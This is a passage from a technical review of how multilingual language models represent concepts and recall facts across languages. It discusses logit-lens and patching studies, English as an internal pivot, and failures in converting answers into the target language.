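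Schut and colleagues argue that in a universal space, the language of the vector should make no difference. That seems right, but the advantage of English could have another cause. A model represents English text more accurately because it has seen more of it, so an English vector may represent the same shared concept with less noise. The experiment can't separate this effect from a special role for English.

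The advantage also doesn't appear in every experiment. Wu and colleagues steered Llama 3 towards positive or negative sentiment while it continued 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese texts. The steering vector was the difference between "Good" and "Bad", or between the equivalent words in the language of the text. The English vector was about as effective as the Spanish or Chinese one. This is what we would expect if the languages share a concept space, though sentiment may be easier to transfer than a specific topic.

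Schut and colleagues also applied the lens to longer texts, whereas earlier studies had mostly looked at single words. When the models generated Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared somewhere in the layers for 71% of words in Gemma 2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Aya-23. This happened much more often for nouns and verbs than for grammatical words, at least in Aya-23 and Llama 3.1. When Llama 3.1 wrote a French sentence about a boat, the words for water, lake and sun first appeared in English, but "du" and "le" did not. A model that translated whole sentences from English would presumably need English grammatical words too, so the pattern suggests that English, where it appears, is tied to the content of individual words.

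### A shared space for more than languages

Wu and colleagues propose that the shared space also covers code, arithmetic, images and sound. They call this the semantic hub hypothesis, after a neuroscience theory that one region of the brain combines information from different senses.

To compare languages, the researchers looked at the models' states for 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences. Translations had more similar states than unrelated sentences, especially in the middle layers. This was true of Llama 2, Llama 3, the Chinese-dominant Baichuan-2, and BLOOM, whose middle layers have no clearly dominant language. In an arithmetic test, the researchers used states for English number words to push a model from "3" towards "2" as it completed "4=1+". The model often wrote "4=1+2+1", adding 1 to keep the sum correct, and did so in more than 90% of cases when the push was strong enough.

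The same lens patterns occur where translation into English is an unlikely explanation. When the image model LLaVA processed plain red, green, blue or black images, which contain no words to translate, the token nearest to its internal state was the English word for the colour in up to about 20% of cases in some middle layers. A state for "red" can apparently lie near the English word simply because that word expresses the concept, and the same could be true of states for French or Chinese words.

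Anthropic has found similar sharing in its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its researchers split the model's computation into features, components that each respond to a recognisable concept, and traced which features activate which others. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Willison, 2025) reports that the same prompt in three languages activated similar chains of features, called circuits. According to *LinguaMap* (2026), Anthropic also found in the same work that English often serves as the default internal representation. The two findings are compatible if the languages share circuits that are biased towards English.

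Similarity to English is, by itself, weak evidence of a lean towards English. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) tests R1-Qwen-32B, a model trained to reason step by step, on mathematics problems and finds that the states for widely used languages are the most similar to those for English. The paper interprets this as convergence towards an English-centred route. But the states would also end up close to those for English if all well-learned languages converged on a neutral space. A better test would also compare the other languages with one another.

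### Models trained on more Japanese or Chinese

Most models in these experiments were trained mainly on English, so it is hard to tell whether English is special or just the language they know best. Models with other training data help to separate these two explanations. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 with two Japanese models of the same size on the three tasks from the original Llama 2 study. Wu and colleagues tested Baichuan-2 on sentences from Wikipedia. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) compared Aya-23 with Llama 3.1 and a Chinese version of Llama 2 on translation. All three studies used the logit lens.

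| Model | Training data | Main language in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English |
| Swallow 13B | Llama 2, then 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp 13B | half English, half Japanese | Japanese for Japanese and Chinese targets, English for French |
| Baichuan-2 7B | mostly Chinese | Chinese, even for English text |
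| Chinese-LLaMA-2 7B | Llama 2, then large amounts of Chinese | Chinese |
| Aya-23 8B | 23 languages, fairly balanced | English, with several others |

Swallow and Chinese-LLaMA-2 both started as Llama 2, so further training was enough to change the language in their middle layers. A multilingual model therefore doesn't need to work in English. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) even found a shared space in the middle layers of a small model trained on no English.

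LLM-jp's results come closest to what we would expect if a model used several pivot languages. In the cloze task, Japanese words were considerably more likely than English ones when the target language was Chinese, and English words were more likely when it was French. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the model uses whichever of its two main languages is more closely related to the target. Swallow's results for translation between French and Chinese don't fit this pattern, because Japanese was more likely when the target was French than when it was Chinese.

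"Related" is probably the wrong word, though. Japanese and Chinese belong to different language families, but they share many characters. Zhong and colleagues tried to allow for this by choosing words with different written forms, but some of these words still share characters. The word for "principle" is 原則 in Japanese and 原则 in simplified Chinese, with the same first character. The researchers measured the probability of the whole word, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Some of the apparent preference for Japanese could come from these shared characters.

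Even if the language in the middle layers clearly changed with the target language, this would not prove that the model uses Japanese to produce its answer. Dumas and colleagues found that the model's state can already contain information about the target language before it contains the concept. In a model that is far better at Japanese than Chinese, a shared concept combined with a signal for Chinese could lie nearest to a Japanese word. To show that LLM-jp uses Japanese as a pivot, researchers would have to intervene on the Japanese part of the state and change the answer in Chinese.

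The case for several pivots in Aya-23 is weaker still. When the model translated from English into Chinese, Trinley and colleagues could read several languages from layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. English was the strongest, but the English word was already in the prompt, so this example is weak evidence that the model pivots through English. Across 54 translation tasks, Aya-23 differed from Llama 3.1 in how strongly most of the 13 languages appeared. The output language also affected the middle layers more than the input language did. Both results are compatible with a shared space that also encodes the output language.

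*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a comparison of reasoning models, shows how much a change in training can change the lens results. When CAT-Thinking, a model that reasons in Japanese, was given a science question in English, most of its top tokens were Japanese from the early layers onwards. Qwen-3 and a Swallow model showed many Chinese tokens. The paper treats the lens results as suggestive rather than causal evidence, and its inspection of individual tokens was informal.

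### A signal for English before the content

Some of the best evidence on newer models comes from *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, November 2026), a patching study. Qian and Scherrer looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the state at the last token from the successful run into the failed one, one layer at a time. For comparison, they also inserted states from a different sentence and an average over many sentences. If the inserted state supplies only a language, a state from any sentence should help, but if it supplies content, only a state from the matching sentence should.

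Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, has 34 layers. When the successful translation was into English, copying its state into the failed run at layers 15 and 16 made that run switch to English. States from the matching sentence, from a different sentence and the average state all worked about equally well, so the copied state supplied no usable content at these layers. At layer 17, copying from the matching sentence began to improve the translation, while copying from a different sentence made it worse.

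The result was even clearer for reading comprehension. Qian and Scherrer chose multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. When they inserted the state from the correct run into the incorrect one, accuracy was 22% at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. With a state from a different question, accuracy stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing. So the state at layer 17 carried the answer from one language to the other, although the answer was only a letter from A to D.

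The choice of a particular language other than English came later, and most of these switches began between layers 22 and 24. Related languages, such as Swedish and Norwegian Nynorsk, were hard to switch between at all. The order was the same in Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen, the switch to English came at layer 18, the switch in content at layer 19, and the choice between closely related target languages at layer 28. In Llama, these came at layers 13, 14 and 24.

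Qian and Scherrer call the early signal an English default, which may go too far. The signal came from prompts for English output, so it could be an instruction to write in English, which would not show that the model starts from English when writing in Swahili. In Gemma, other widely used languages in the Latin script also switched at these early layers, so the timing may depend more on how well the model has learned a language than on English itself.

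In either case, the signal for English was separate from the content. Adding the average difference between successful and failed runs produced the same switch for every sentence, which would be hard to explain if the model had to form an English sentence and then translate it. Adding or removing the few features that seemed to represent the languages did not produce the switch, which is evidence against a simple "English" component inside the model.

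This and the earlier interventions favour a shared concept space that leans towards the languages a model learned best, which for most models means English. The evidence against a stronger role for English is less complete, because Qian and Scherrer changed only one state in one layer at a time, so their method could have missed information carried by other tokens.

### From single words to facts

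Most of these experiments concern translation, where the prompt already contains the concept. In a factual question, the model has to retrieve the answer itself. A model that represents "book" or "lemon" independently of language may still rely on a particular language to recall the capital of Canada.

Schut and colleagues tested capital cities in English, German, Dutch and French. They found that the states that mattered for the answer were in roughly the same layers in all four languages. They then mixed the states from two versions of the same question:

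mixed state = α × state for the Dutch question + (1 − α) × state for the English question

As α goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves from English to Dutch. If the model stored the answer in incompatible forms for the two languages, accuracy should collapse at intermediate values of α. It generally stayed between its levels for the two languages, and the main change was in the language of the answer, which was most often English. The model therefore seems to represent "Ottawa" in compatible ways in English and Dutch. But these languages are closely related and share a script, and capitals are among the facts a model is most likely to have learned in each of them, so the result may not extend to a founding year that appears only on a Hindi page.

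Relying on one internal language could also lead a model towards the wrong fact. Zhong and colleagues asked models questions whose answers differ between cultures, such as the month in which the school year starts in Japan (April). The middle layers tended towards answers typical of the culture of the model's main internal language, and later layers moved towards the answer that suited the target language. The test was small and relied on the logit lens. If the pattern is real, however, the middle layers can contain the wrong answer, and the last layers sometimes have to correct the fact as well as translate it.

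## How does recall proceed when the question is not in English?

The three-step account of recall, in which the model enriches the subject, brings in the relation and extracts the answer, comes from English prompts. Fierro and colleagues tested how much of this also holds in ten other languages, using three models:

- XGLM, a Meta model with 7.5 billion parameters and 32 layers, which learned from 30 languages.
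- EuroLLM, with 9 billion parameters and 42 layers, which learned from 35 languages.
- mT5, a Google model with 3.7 billion parameters, which learned from 101 languages.

XGLM and EuroLLM are decoder-only models, with a single stack of layers, like GPT-2 and Llama. mT5 has two stacks of 24 layers each, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processes the whole sentence in both directions, with a marker where the answer belongs. The decoder then generates the missing words, and each of its layers can use the encoder's output through cross-attention.

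The facts came from mParaRel, a dataset of fact triples with machine-translated templates and several phrasings for each relation. Fierro and colleagues tried every phrasing and kept a fact only if the model gave exactly the right answer to at least one of them. They also dropped prompts that contain the answer, such as "Microsoft Outlook is developed by". The number of facts left varied widely.

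| Facts answered correctly | XGLM | EuroLLM | mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,812 | 2,332 | 1,543 |
| Spanish | 1,380 | 1,913 | 1,192 |
| Russian | 830 | 1,680 | 683 |
| Korean | 116 | 308 | 630 |
| Hebrew | 13 | 107 | 565 |
| Japanese | 6 | 42 | 358 |

XGLM recalled 43.7% of the facts correctly in English, but only 6 of 1,790 (0.3%) in Japanese. Word order may be part of the reason, because a decoder-only model needs a sentence that ends with the answer, and Japanese sentences normally end with the verb. Fierro and colleagues left Japanese, Hebrew and Persian out of their main analyses of both decoder-only models, and also left Korean out of their main analyses of XGLM.

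### Damaging the subject and restoring one part

To find which parts of a model matter for a fact, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed on GPT-2. It takes three runs of the same prompt, for example "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and the researchers save all its internal states.
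2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, so that "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put one saved state back.

The measure is how much of the answer comes back:

indirect effect = probability of the answer in the restored run − probability in the corrupted run

Across 1,000 English statements, the noise lowered the probability of the answer by 18.6 points on average. Restoring a single state, at the subject's last token after layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. When Meng and colleagues restored only the output of the MLP blocks or of attention at that token, they recovered up to 6.6 points with the MLP blocks and 1.6 with attention. They called this location the early site. They also found a late site, at the last token of the prompt in the upper layers, where attention mattered more.

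Fierro and colleagues found the early MLP site in EuroLLM and mT5, with very similar patterns across languages. In mT5, the site covered all the encoder layers. XGLM had no early MLP site, even in English, so this difference has little to do with the language of the question.

The late site differed from GPT-2's in all three multilingual models, where restoring late MLP blocks helped a lot, as did restoring late attention. This result depends somewhat on the measure. Fierro and colleagues relied mainly on the answer's logit because they thought probabilities exaggerated the effect of some tokens. Measured by probability, attention at the subject's last token looked more important in EuroLLM than the MLP blocks at the end of the prompt.

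Multilingual training alone doesn't seem to produce a strong late MLP effect either. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies models that fill in blanks in any order alongside ordinary ones, traced four newer models, including one from the multilingual Qwen family. It found an early site carried mainly by MLP blocks and a late site dominated by attention, as in GPT-2.

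### What the last token reads

Causal tracing shows where information about the subject is, but not when it moves. For that, Fierro and colleagues used attention knockout, the method with which Geva and colleagues stopped GPT-2's last token from reading chosen positions. The cuts covered six layers at a time in XGLM, seven in EuroLLM and four in mT5, and the measure was the relative change in the answer's probability:

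change = (probability after the cut − probability before) ÷ probability before

If the answer falls from 40% to 10%, the change is −75%.

In all three models and in every language, cutting off the subject did the most damage in the later layers, as it does in English. The pattern for the other tokens, which express the relation, was less consistent. In GPT-2, their information arrives before the subject's. In XGLM, they mattered most in the early layers but stayed important to the end, and in EuroLLM and mT5 their importance peaked twice, once early and once late.

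The late peak may occur because these tokens carry two kinds of information. The words "La capital de" express a relation and show that the sentence is in Spanish. Information about the relation could reach the last token early, and information about the language could reach it late. Knockout can't separate the two because it cuts off the whole group of tokens at once.

### The part that late MLP blocks play

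In GPT-2, judging by the logit lens, attention extracted the answer for about twice as many prompts as the MLP blocks did. Fierro and colleagues counted these extraction events in XGLM and EuroLLM and found that the MLP blocks accounted for a much larger share than in GPT-2.

This could be misleading if attention finds the answer first and the MLP blocks then repeat it. Fierro and colleagues therefore counted the MLP events with no earlier attention event for the same prompt. For most languages, the MLP blocks still extracted answers by themselves. English was the exception, with attention dominating as in GPT-2. In mT5, cross-attention did most of the extraction, with peaks at decoder layers 19 and 22.

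So the same model seems to extract answers differently depending on the language. But the difference could come from how the test counts extractions, because it includes only those where the top word is the one the model finally writes. Suppose an attention layer retrieves the concept of Buddhism for a Japanese question, and the lens shows it as "Buddhism", which the test does not count. If an MLP block then converts the concept into 仏教, the test attributes the extraction to the MLP, although attention retrieved the fact. English needs no such conversion, which would explain why attention dominates there. Fierro and colleagues did not test this explanation, and late MLP blocks may also supply some facts themselves.

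Newer work on larger models finds that their components divide the task differently. In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) studied questions that require two facts, such as "What is the capital of the tennis player Rod Laver's country?", in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. To answer, the model has to recall that Laver is from Australia and that Australia's capital is Canberra. In Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, they copied the output of MLP blocks or attention at the end of the prompt from a run in one language into a run in another, and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

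The results for the MLP blocks were nearly the same across all 20 language combinations. The effect was almost zero in the early layers, rose steeply after about layer 60 of 80, and spiked at the end. The results for attention varied much more between combinations. Kim and colleagues conclude that MLP blocks store facts independently of language, while attention routes information in language-specific ways. The first conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because similar curves show only that MLP outputs matter at similar depths, not that they contain the same information. The spike in the last layers could also come from MLP blocks choosing words in the target language.

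The evidence on attention is more direct. Kim and colleagues identified some heads that matter in all five languages and others that matter mainly in one. The sets for single languages hardly overlapped. In Llama, two sets shared on average 1.7% of their combined heads. The overlap is low partly because the method removed the heads common to all five languages before choosing the rest. But heads important in two or three languages could still have appeared in several sets, and few did.

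### Moving a state from English into Spanish

None of these methods shows when the language of the answer enters the process. To find out, Fierro and colleagues patched the state at the last token from one prompt into another. The model answers both prompts correctly without patching, and its later layers can still access the subject of the receiving prompt. They ran three versions of the experiment, each changing different parts of the prompt.

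This test copies the model's state from "The capital of France is" into "The language spoken in Germany is", which is in the same language but has a different relation and subject. If the copied state doesn't contain anything useful yet, the model should still answer "German". If it contains the relation but not the answer, the model will combine "capital" with Germany, the subject of the second prompt, and answer "Berlin". If it already contains the answer, the model will answer "Paris".

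In 1,000 such pairs, copying the state from lower layers produced answers like "Berlin", while copying it from higher layers produced answers like "Paris". The change occurred at about the layers where the logit lens had detected extraction events. This is a useful check on the lens, which might only have detected when an answer already present became readable. If so, copying from earlier layers should also have produced "Paris".

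The two prompts now differ in language and subject but share the same relation. The state comes from "France's capital is" and goes into the Spanish prompt "La capital de Alemania es" ("The capital of Germany is"). Spanish spelling distinguishes the four possible answers: "Paris", "París", "Berlin" and "Berlín".

| Output | Language | Country | What the copied state supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlín | Spanish | Germany | neither the language nor the answer |
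| Berlin | English | Germany | the language, but not the answer |
| París | Spanish | France | the answer, but not the language |
| Paris | English | France | both |

When the model answers "Berlin", the English can only have come from the copied state, because the prompt is in Spanish. France also comes only from that state, so if the state had already contained the answer, the model would have written "Paris". Instead, the later layers attended to "Alemania" and retrieved Germany's capital, in English. The copied state therefore specified what to look for and which language to answer in, but had not yet fixed the country.

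Both prompts in this swap ask for a capital, so the swap alone does not prove that the relation came from the English state. The evidence for that comes from the first swap, in which the model answered "Berlin" to a question about a language.

EuroLLM gave "Berlin"-type answers in 34.2% of the English–Spanish pairs whose spellings differ, and "París"-type answers in 5.0%. For Korean, the figures were 75.7% and 0.1%. XGLM and mT5 showed the same imbalance. The language therefore usually reaches the last token before the answer does, just before extraction begins. But about two thirds of EuroLLM's Spanish pairs never produced a "Berlin"-type answer, so the evidence for this intermediate stage is much weaker in some languages than in others.

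Copying the English state from the middle layers of a decoder-only model lowered the probability of the correct answer in the other language only slightly, and for some languages raised it. For those languages, the English prompt had apparently produced a better representation of the relation at that depth than the original prompt had.

The third swap changes the language and the relation but keeps the subject, to test whether the relation and the language enter the state together. It puts the state for "France's capital is" into "El idioma oficial de Francia es" ("The official language of France is"). If the model answers "París", the state supplied the relation but not yet the language. If it answers the Spanish question in English, with "French", the state supplied the language but not yet the relation. The table gives the percentage of pairs that produced each type of answer.

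| Receiving language | EuroLLM: "París" / "French" | XGLM: "París" / "French" | mT5: "París" / "French" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 41.7 / 2.8 | 18.0 / 3.7 | 0.8 / 7.6 |
| Russian | 61.7 / 9.3 | 64.8 / 4.1 | 6.3 / 8.9 |
| Korean | 71.4 / 5.1 | 41.3 / 21.7 | 2.4 / 12.1 |

The two decoder-only models usually encoded the relation before the language. A state from the middle layers could represent "capital of" without specifying English or Spanish. This pattern was absent in EuroLLM for Vietnamese, which was not among its training languages. Out of about 100 pairs, only 4 gave the first type of answer and 8 gave the second.

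The number of pairs can overstate the evidence. The second swap used 962 English–Hebrew pairs for XGLM, but the model got only 13 Hebrew facts right, so each fact must have appeared in more than 70 pairs on average. The 134 Japanese pairs came from the 6 Japanese facts.

### The last token as a function vector

Fierro and colleagues describe the state at the last token as a function vector. The term comes from Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, who gave models prompts with several examples of a task, such as words followed by their opposites. They looked for attention heads whose average output on these prompts could restore the right answer after they had shuffled the examples. The function vector for a task is the sum of these averages:

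function vector = average output of head 1 + average output of head 2 + … + average output of head k

In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues built the vector from ten attention heads. With no examples in the prompt, adding it to the model's state at layer 9 raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. One task was to name a country's capital. The vector makes the model do this for whichever country is in the prompt, but does not itself contain any particular country's capital.

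The state that produces "Berlin" does something similar. In the middle layers it amounts to "the capital of …", and slightly later to "the capital of …, in English". The later layers then apply it to Germany. Fierro and colleagues use the term "function vector" more loosely than Todd and colleagues, because they replaced the whole state and did not identify the heads that carry the relation or the language.

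Research on function vectors in the original sense also suggests that models can represent a task separately from the language of its output. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) made vectors for translating English words into French, German or Spanish. Each vector also raised the model's ranking of correct translations in other languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. In one example, Llama 3.2 3B received only an English word for "password", and the vector raised the probability of the Spanish "contraseña", the Chinese 密码 and the Czech "heslo", among other words. Most of the ten most important heads were the same for three target languages. But the models had only 2 to 3 billion parameters, and a word can rise thousands of places without becoming the model's answer. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in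 Large Language Models* (2026) found that vectors for recognising emotions also carry over between languages.

*Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024) also supports the first stage in English. It applied the logit lens to the last token in Mistral 7B. At layers 7 and 16, some of the top words expressed the relation, and at layer 27 the top word was the correct answer.

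### Why the order differs in mT5 and in translation

In mT5, the third swap rarely produced the "París" type of answer. Other swaps indicated that the relation arrives at about decoder layers 15 to 21 and the language at about layers 15 to 19. Fierro and colleagues conclude that the two arrive at around the same time. Their counts slightly favour the language arriving first, since the "French" type was more common than the "París" type in every language they tested, but both types were rare.

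Fierro and colleagues suggest that the architecture explains the difference between mT5 and the decoder-only models. In a decoder-only model, the states for "capital" and "Alemania" change from layer to layer, so the last token has to read each piece of information when it becomes available. In mT5, the encoder finishes before the decoder starts, and every decoder layer sees the same output, so reading the relation early has no advantage. This explanation is reasonable, but mT5 also differs from the other models in size, training data and training task, and they did not vary the architecture alone.

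The order also looks different in translation, where Dumas and colleagues found that the output language came before the concept. Fierro and colleagues attribute this to the task, because the last token first encodes the function the model has to carry out. In a translation prompt, that function is to translate into a certain language. In a factual question, it is to find a capital or an official language, and the language of the answer is added later.

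The two results are closer than they appear, because the studies compared different things. Dumas and colleagues compared the language with the content of the answer, such as "book" or "lemon", while Fierro and colleagues compared it with the relation. In both studies, the language reached the last token before the answer did. Both results would fit a sequence for decoder-only models in which the task comes first, then the output language, then the answer. In translation, the task and the output language are nearly the same thing.

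### What correct answers leave out

The swaps suggest that the subject's state is largely independent of language, since a query formed in English can retrieve Berlin from a state formed for "Alemania". But Fierro and colleagues studied only facts that the model answers correctly in the language of the question. If a town's Spanish name produced a state from which the model could retrieve nothing, the model would probably have answered wrongly, and the town would not have been in the sample. Recall may therefore succeed only when the subject's state is shared across languages, which may not be the case for every subject.

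*On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) found that models answer more consistently across languages when they map the names of subjects and answers in those languages into a shared space. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the mapping succeeds for some names and fails for others.

For the same reason, the experiments cannot show why recall fails. Finding out why requires studying wrong answers, as Lu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues did.

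## Can a model find the answer and then lose it in the last layers?

Wang and colleagues studied cases where a model is right in English and wrong in another language, such as the Chinese question about Canada's capital that Llama 2 answers with "Toronto". They conclude that the main point of failure is late conversion, the step in the last layers that turns an answer from the shared concept space into words of the target language. If they are right, much of the cross-lingual gap arises during output, and repairing a few layers could remove that part.

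### The KLAR dataset

Wang and colleagues built KLAR from an older multilingual collection. Every prompt is a question followed by "The answer is:" or its equivalent in another language. They dropped relations with more than one right answer, such as which country borders another, and relations with fewer than 30 facts. This left 2,619 facts in 17 languages and 20 relations. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote and translated the question templates. The researchers checked the Chinese, Spanish and Japanese versions by hand and the others by translating them back into English.

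More than half of the facts belong to four relations: official languages, capitals, the places they are capitals of, and continents. Most of these facts are well known, so the results may not extend to obscure ones.

The tests covered Llama 2 7B in 12 languages and BLOOM-560M, a much smaller model, in seven. These were the KLAR languages each model had learned. English made up 31.3% of BLOOM's training data, which was more balanced across languages than Llama 2's.

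### How the answer develops from layer to layer

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to rank all the words in the vocabulary at each layer, then noted the ranks of the correct answer in the target language and its English equivalent. For questions that Llama 2 answers correctly, both words rise steeply from about layer 12. After layer 28 of 32, the word in the target language keeps rising while the English word falls.

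The similarity of internal states gives a second view of the same process. At the last token, the states for an English question and its translation have an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 in the middle layers. To find out what they have in common, Wang and colleagues compared three kinds of pairs, each with one question in English and one in another language:

- the same fact, such as the capital of Canada in both
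- the same relation with a different subject, such as the capital of Canada and the capital of Spain
- a different relation and subject, such as the capital of Canada and the official language of Spain

The layer at which each kind of pair becomes less similar indicates what the model is working on.

| What begins to separate the states | Llama 2 7B (32 layers) | BLOOM-560M (24 layers) |
|---|---|---|
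| The relation | about layer 9 | about layer 9 |
| The answer | layer 12 | layer 15 |
| The language | layer 28 | layer 19 |

This comparison is more informative than the raw similarity, which is high in Llama 2's early layers partly because most prompts end with a colon.

The order seems to conflict with experiments by Fierro and colleagues, in which the language usually reached the last token before the answer did. But an early signal could specify the language before the model forms the word in that language. That signal might be too small a part of the state to affect the similarity much.

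Wang and colleagues also identified the language of the ten most likely words at each layer. In Llama 2, English dominated from the middle layers upwards. In BLOOM, the words were in a mixture of English, French, Spanish, German and other languages. In both models the mixture was similar whichever language the question was in, as we would expect from a shared concept space. Because English dominates in Llama 2, an intermediate English answer is much easier to see there, which is why all the individual failures that Wang and colleagues present come from that model.

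### From Ottawa to Toronto

The correct Chinese answer to the Canada question is 渥太华 (Ottawa). Llama 2 has apparently retrieved the capital by the middle layers, because the lens shows "Ottawa" in English. In the last layers, 渥太华 should replace the English word, but 多伦多 (Toronto) does instead. Wang and colleagues show the same pattern for the capitals of the Netherlands in Spanish, West Germany in Chinese, Texas in Korean and Arizona in Japanese. The correct English word ranks first in the middle or upper layers, and then a wrong word in the target language overtakes the correct one.

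These examples are good evidence that a model can have the right answer available and still give a wrong one. It is less clear that the model "mistranslates" the answer, since Toronto and Ottawa are different cities. The last layers may link Canada directly to 多伦多 (Toronto), perhaps because Toronto appears often in Chinese text about Canada. Fierro and colleagues found that late MLP blocks often seem to extract answers by themselves in languages other than English. If that happens here, the model has two competing answers and outputs the one specific to Chinese.

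Wang and colleagues averaged the rank curves over all the failures to show that the pattern is general. On average, the correct answer rises in the middle layers, as it does when the model gets the question right, but the wrong answer overtakes it near the final layer.

However, very different results can have the same average rank. Suppose the correct English word ranks first for nine questions out of ten and 1,001st for the other one. Its average rank is 101. The average would also be 101 if the word ranked 101st every time, but then the model would never have come close to finding the answer. The curves therefore can't show what share of the failures look like the Canada example.

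The layer where the wrong answer takes the lead doesn't show where the error began, either. Words in the target language rank first only in the last layers, whether they are right or wrong. If Toronto were already Llama 2's answer at layer 20, 多伦多 would still overtake 渥太华 after layer 28. A curve for the English word "Toronto" would help distinguish an early error from a late one, but Wang and colleagues tracked the wrong answer only in the target language.

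### A shortcut past the last layers

If the last layers spoil a correct answer, bypassing them should help. Wang and colleagues replaced them with a linear function that takes the state h at layer 30 of Llama 2, or layer 21 of BLOOM, and estimates the final state:

f(h) = β × J × h + b

J is an average Jacobian, a matrix that describes how small changes in the earlier state affect the final one. The vector b is the average of what this leaves unexplained:

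b = average of (final state − J × h)

J tends to underestimate how much the final state changes, so the researchers multiplied J by a number β, which they chose separately for each language. They calculated J and b for each language from 25 correctly answered facts per relation, so that the function would represent successful conversion. For the Canada question, the shortcut produces the right answer, 渥太华.

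The table compares average accuracy across languages, in percent, with three alternatives.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | BLOOM-560M |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.47 | 43.24 |
| Linear shortcut | 76.08 | 51.67 |
| Fine-tuning on 25 facts per relation and language | 72.26 | 31.73 |
| Translating the question into English and the answer back | 53.88 | 28.03 |
| Reading a word before the last layers and translating it | 13.93 | 15.68 |

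The shortcut also increased the overlap between the facts each model got right in different languages, from 70.4% to 75.5% in Llama 2 and from 54.2% to 60.3% in BLOOM.

The alternatives to the shortcut are weaker comparisons than they look. Translation relied on Google Translate, and an answer counted only if it contained the expected name, so a different but acceptable form of the name would be marked wrong. Even so, translation raised Llama 2's accuracy in Chinese from 53.9% to 60.4%, almost as much as the shortcut did. Reading a word early lowered accuracy even in English, from 81.4% to 43.1%, so its failure has little to do with language. The fine-tuning result for Llama 2 is uncertain. Wang and colleagues give an average of 72.26%, but their scores for the individual languages average about 68.5%, which would mean that fine-tuning made the model slightly worse.

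The shortcut removed about a sixth of Llama 2's errors and a slightly smaller share of BLOOM's, which is too little to show that late conversion is the main problem. A linear function is a crude replacement for the last layers, so a better one might correct more errors. But Wang and colleagues tested the shortcut on all of KLAR, including the facts they had used to build it, and chose its settings to maximise accuracy, which could have inflated the gain. The true share of errors caused by late conversion could therefore be higher or lower than these results suggest.

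A bigger problem is that accuracy in English improved too, from 81.4% to 85.1% in Llama 2 and from 46.8% to 58.2% in BLOOM. Llama 2 should need little conversion to get from an English-leaning concept space to English. Its gap between English and the average of the other languages narrowed only from 10.8 points to 9.8, and BLOOM's widened from 4.2 to 7.7. The shortcut must therefore do something more general than repairing conversion. The vector b is the same for every question in a language, so it might make words that look like answers more likely. BLOOM's largest gain, from 18.7% to 55.7%, was on continents, where there are only a few possible answers.

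Some of the gain seems specific to certain languages. In Llama 2, Chinese improved by 7.5 points and Japanese by 7.4, about twice as much as English. Late conversion may well be worse in these languages, but most of the 27.5-point gap between Chinese and English remained.

### Counting failures of translation

To find where models fail most often, researchers have to count individual cases. Lu and colleagues did this for factual questions. Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) did it for a simpler task, translating single words, in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*. They hypothesize that a model first solves a task largely independently of the target language, then translates the result internally, and that this translation causes a large share of the errors in languages with little training data.

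They tested Aya-23 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 400 words, with three source languages (Spanish, Hindi and Telugu) and 36 target languages, which makes 108 pairs. With the logit lens, they checked whether the right meaning appeared in an intermediate layer in any language except the source language. The share of failures that they attribute to translation is:

translation share = (words right in an intermediate layer − words right in the output) ÷ words wrong in the output

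Suppose a model translates 100 Spanish words into Marathi. The right meaning appears in an intermediate layer for 75 words, and the final answer is right for 25. The right meaning appeared in an intermediate layer for 50 of the 75 failures, so the translation share is 50/75, or 67%.

The translation share was over half in 65% of the language pairs for Aya-23 and 78% for Llama 3.1. For Spanish to Marathi in Llama 3.1, it was 91.1%. In both models, more than 90% of the correct final answers had appeared earlier in another language, which supports the idea of two stages. English accounted for only 48.5% of the correct intermediate words in Llama 3.1 and 30.7% in Aya-23. When Bafna and colleagues repeated the test on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 with four language pairs, the translation share was lower but still high.

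The method probably overstates the share, because it counts an intermediate answer as correct if it is right in any of several layers and any of dozens of languages, but checks the final answer only once, in one language. A correct word that appears briefly in one layer may not be an answer the model had settled on.

The source language also made a large difference. The average translation share in Aya-23 was 71.6% from Spanish and 59.6% from Hindi, but only 17.5% from Telugu, which the model doesn't officially support. For Telugu words, the right meaning appeared in an intermediate layer only about a quarter of the time, so most failures came before translation. The Telugu result may be the best guide to factual questions, where the question and answer are usually in the same weak language. Word translation involves no factual recall, though, and Bafna and colleagues do not claim that their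 result holds for every task.

### Features that select the output language

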